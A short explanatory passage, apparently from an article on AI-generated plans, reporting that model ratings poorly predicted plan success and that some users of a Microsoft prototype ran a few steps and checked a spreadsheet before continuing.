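A plan's apparent quality is also a weak guide to whether it will succeed. When Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the housework plans, the ratings accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. Users can rely less on the plan as a forecast by approving fewer steps at a time. Microsoft's prototype let people run the first few steps, inspect the spreadsheet and then continue, and six of the 24 participants did so.
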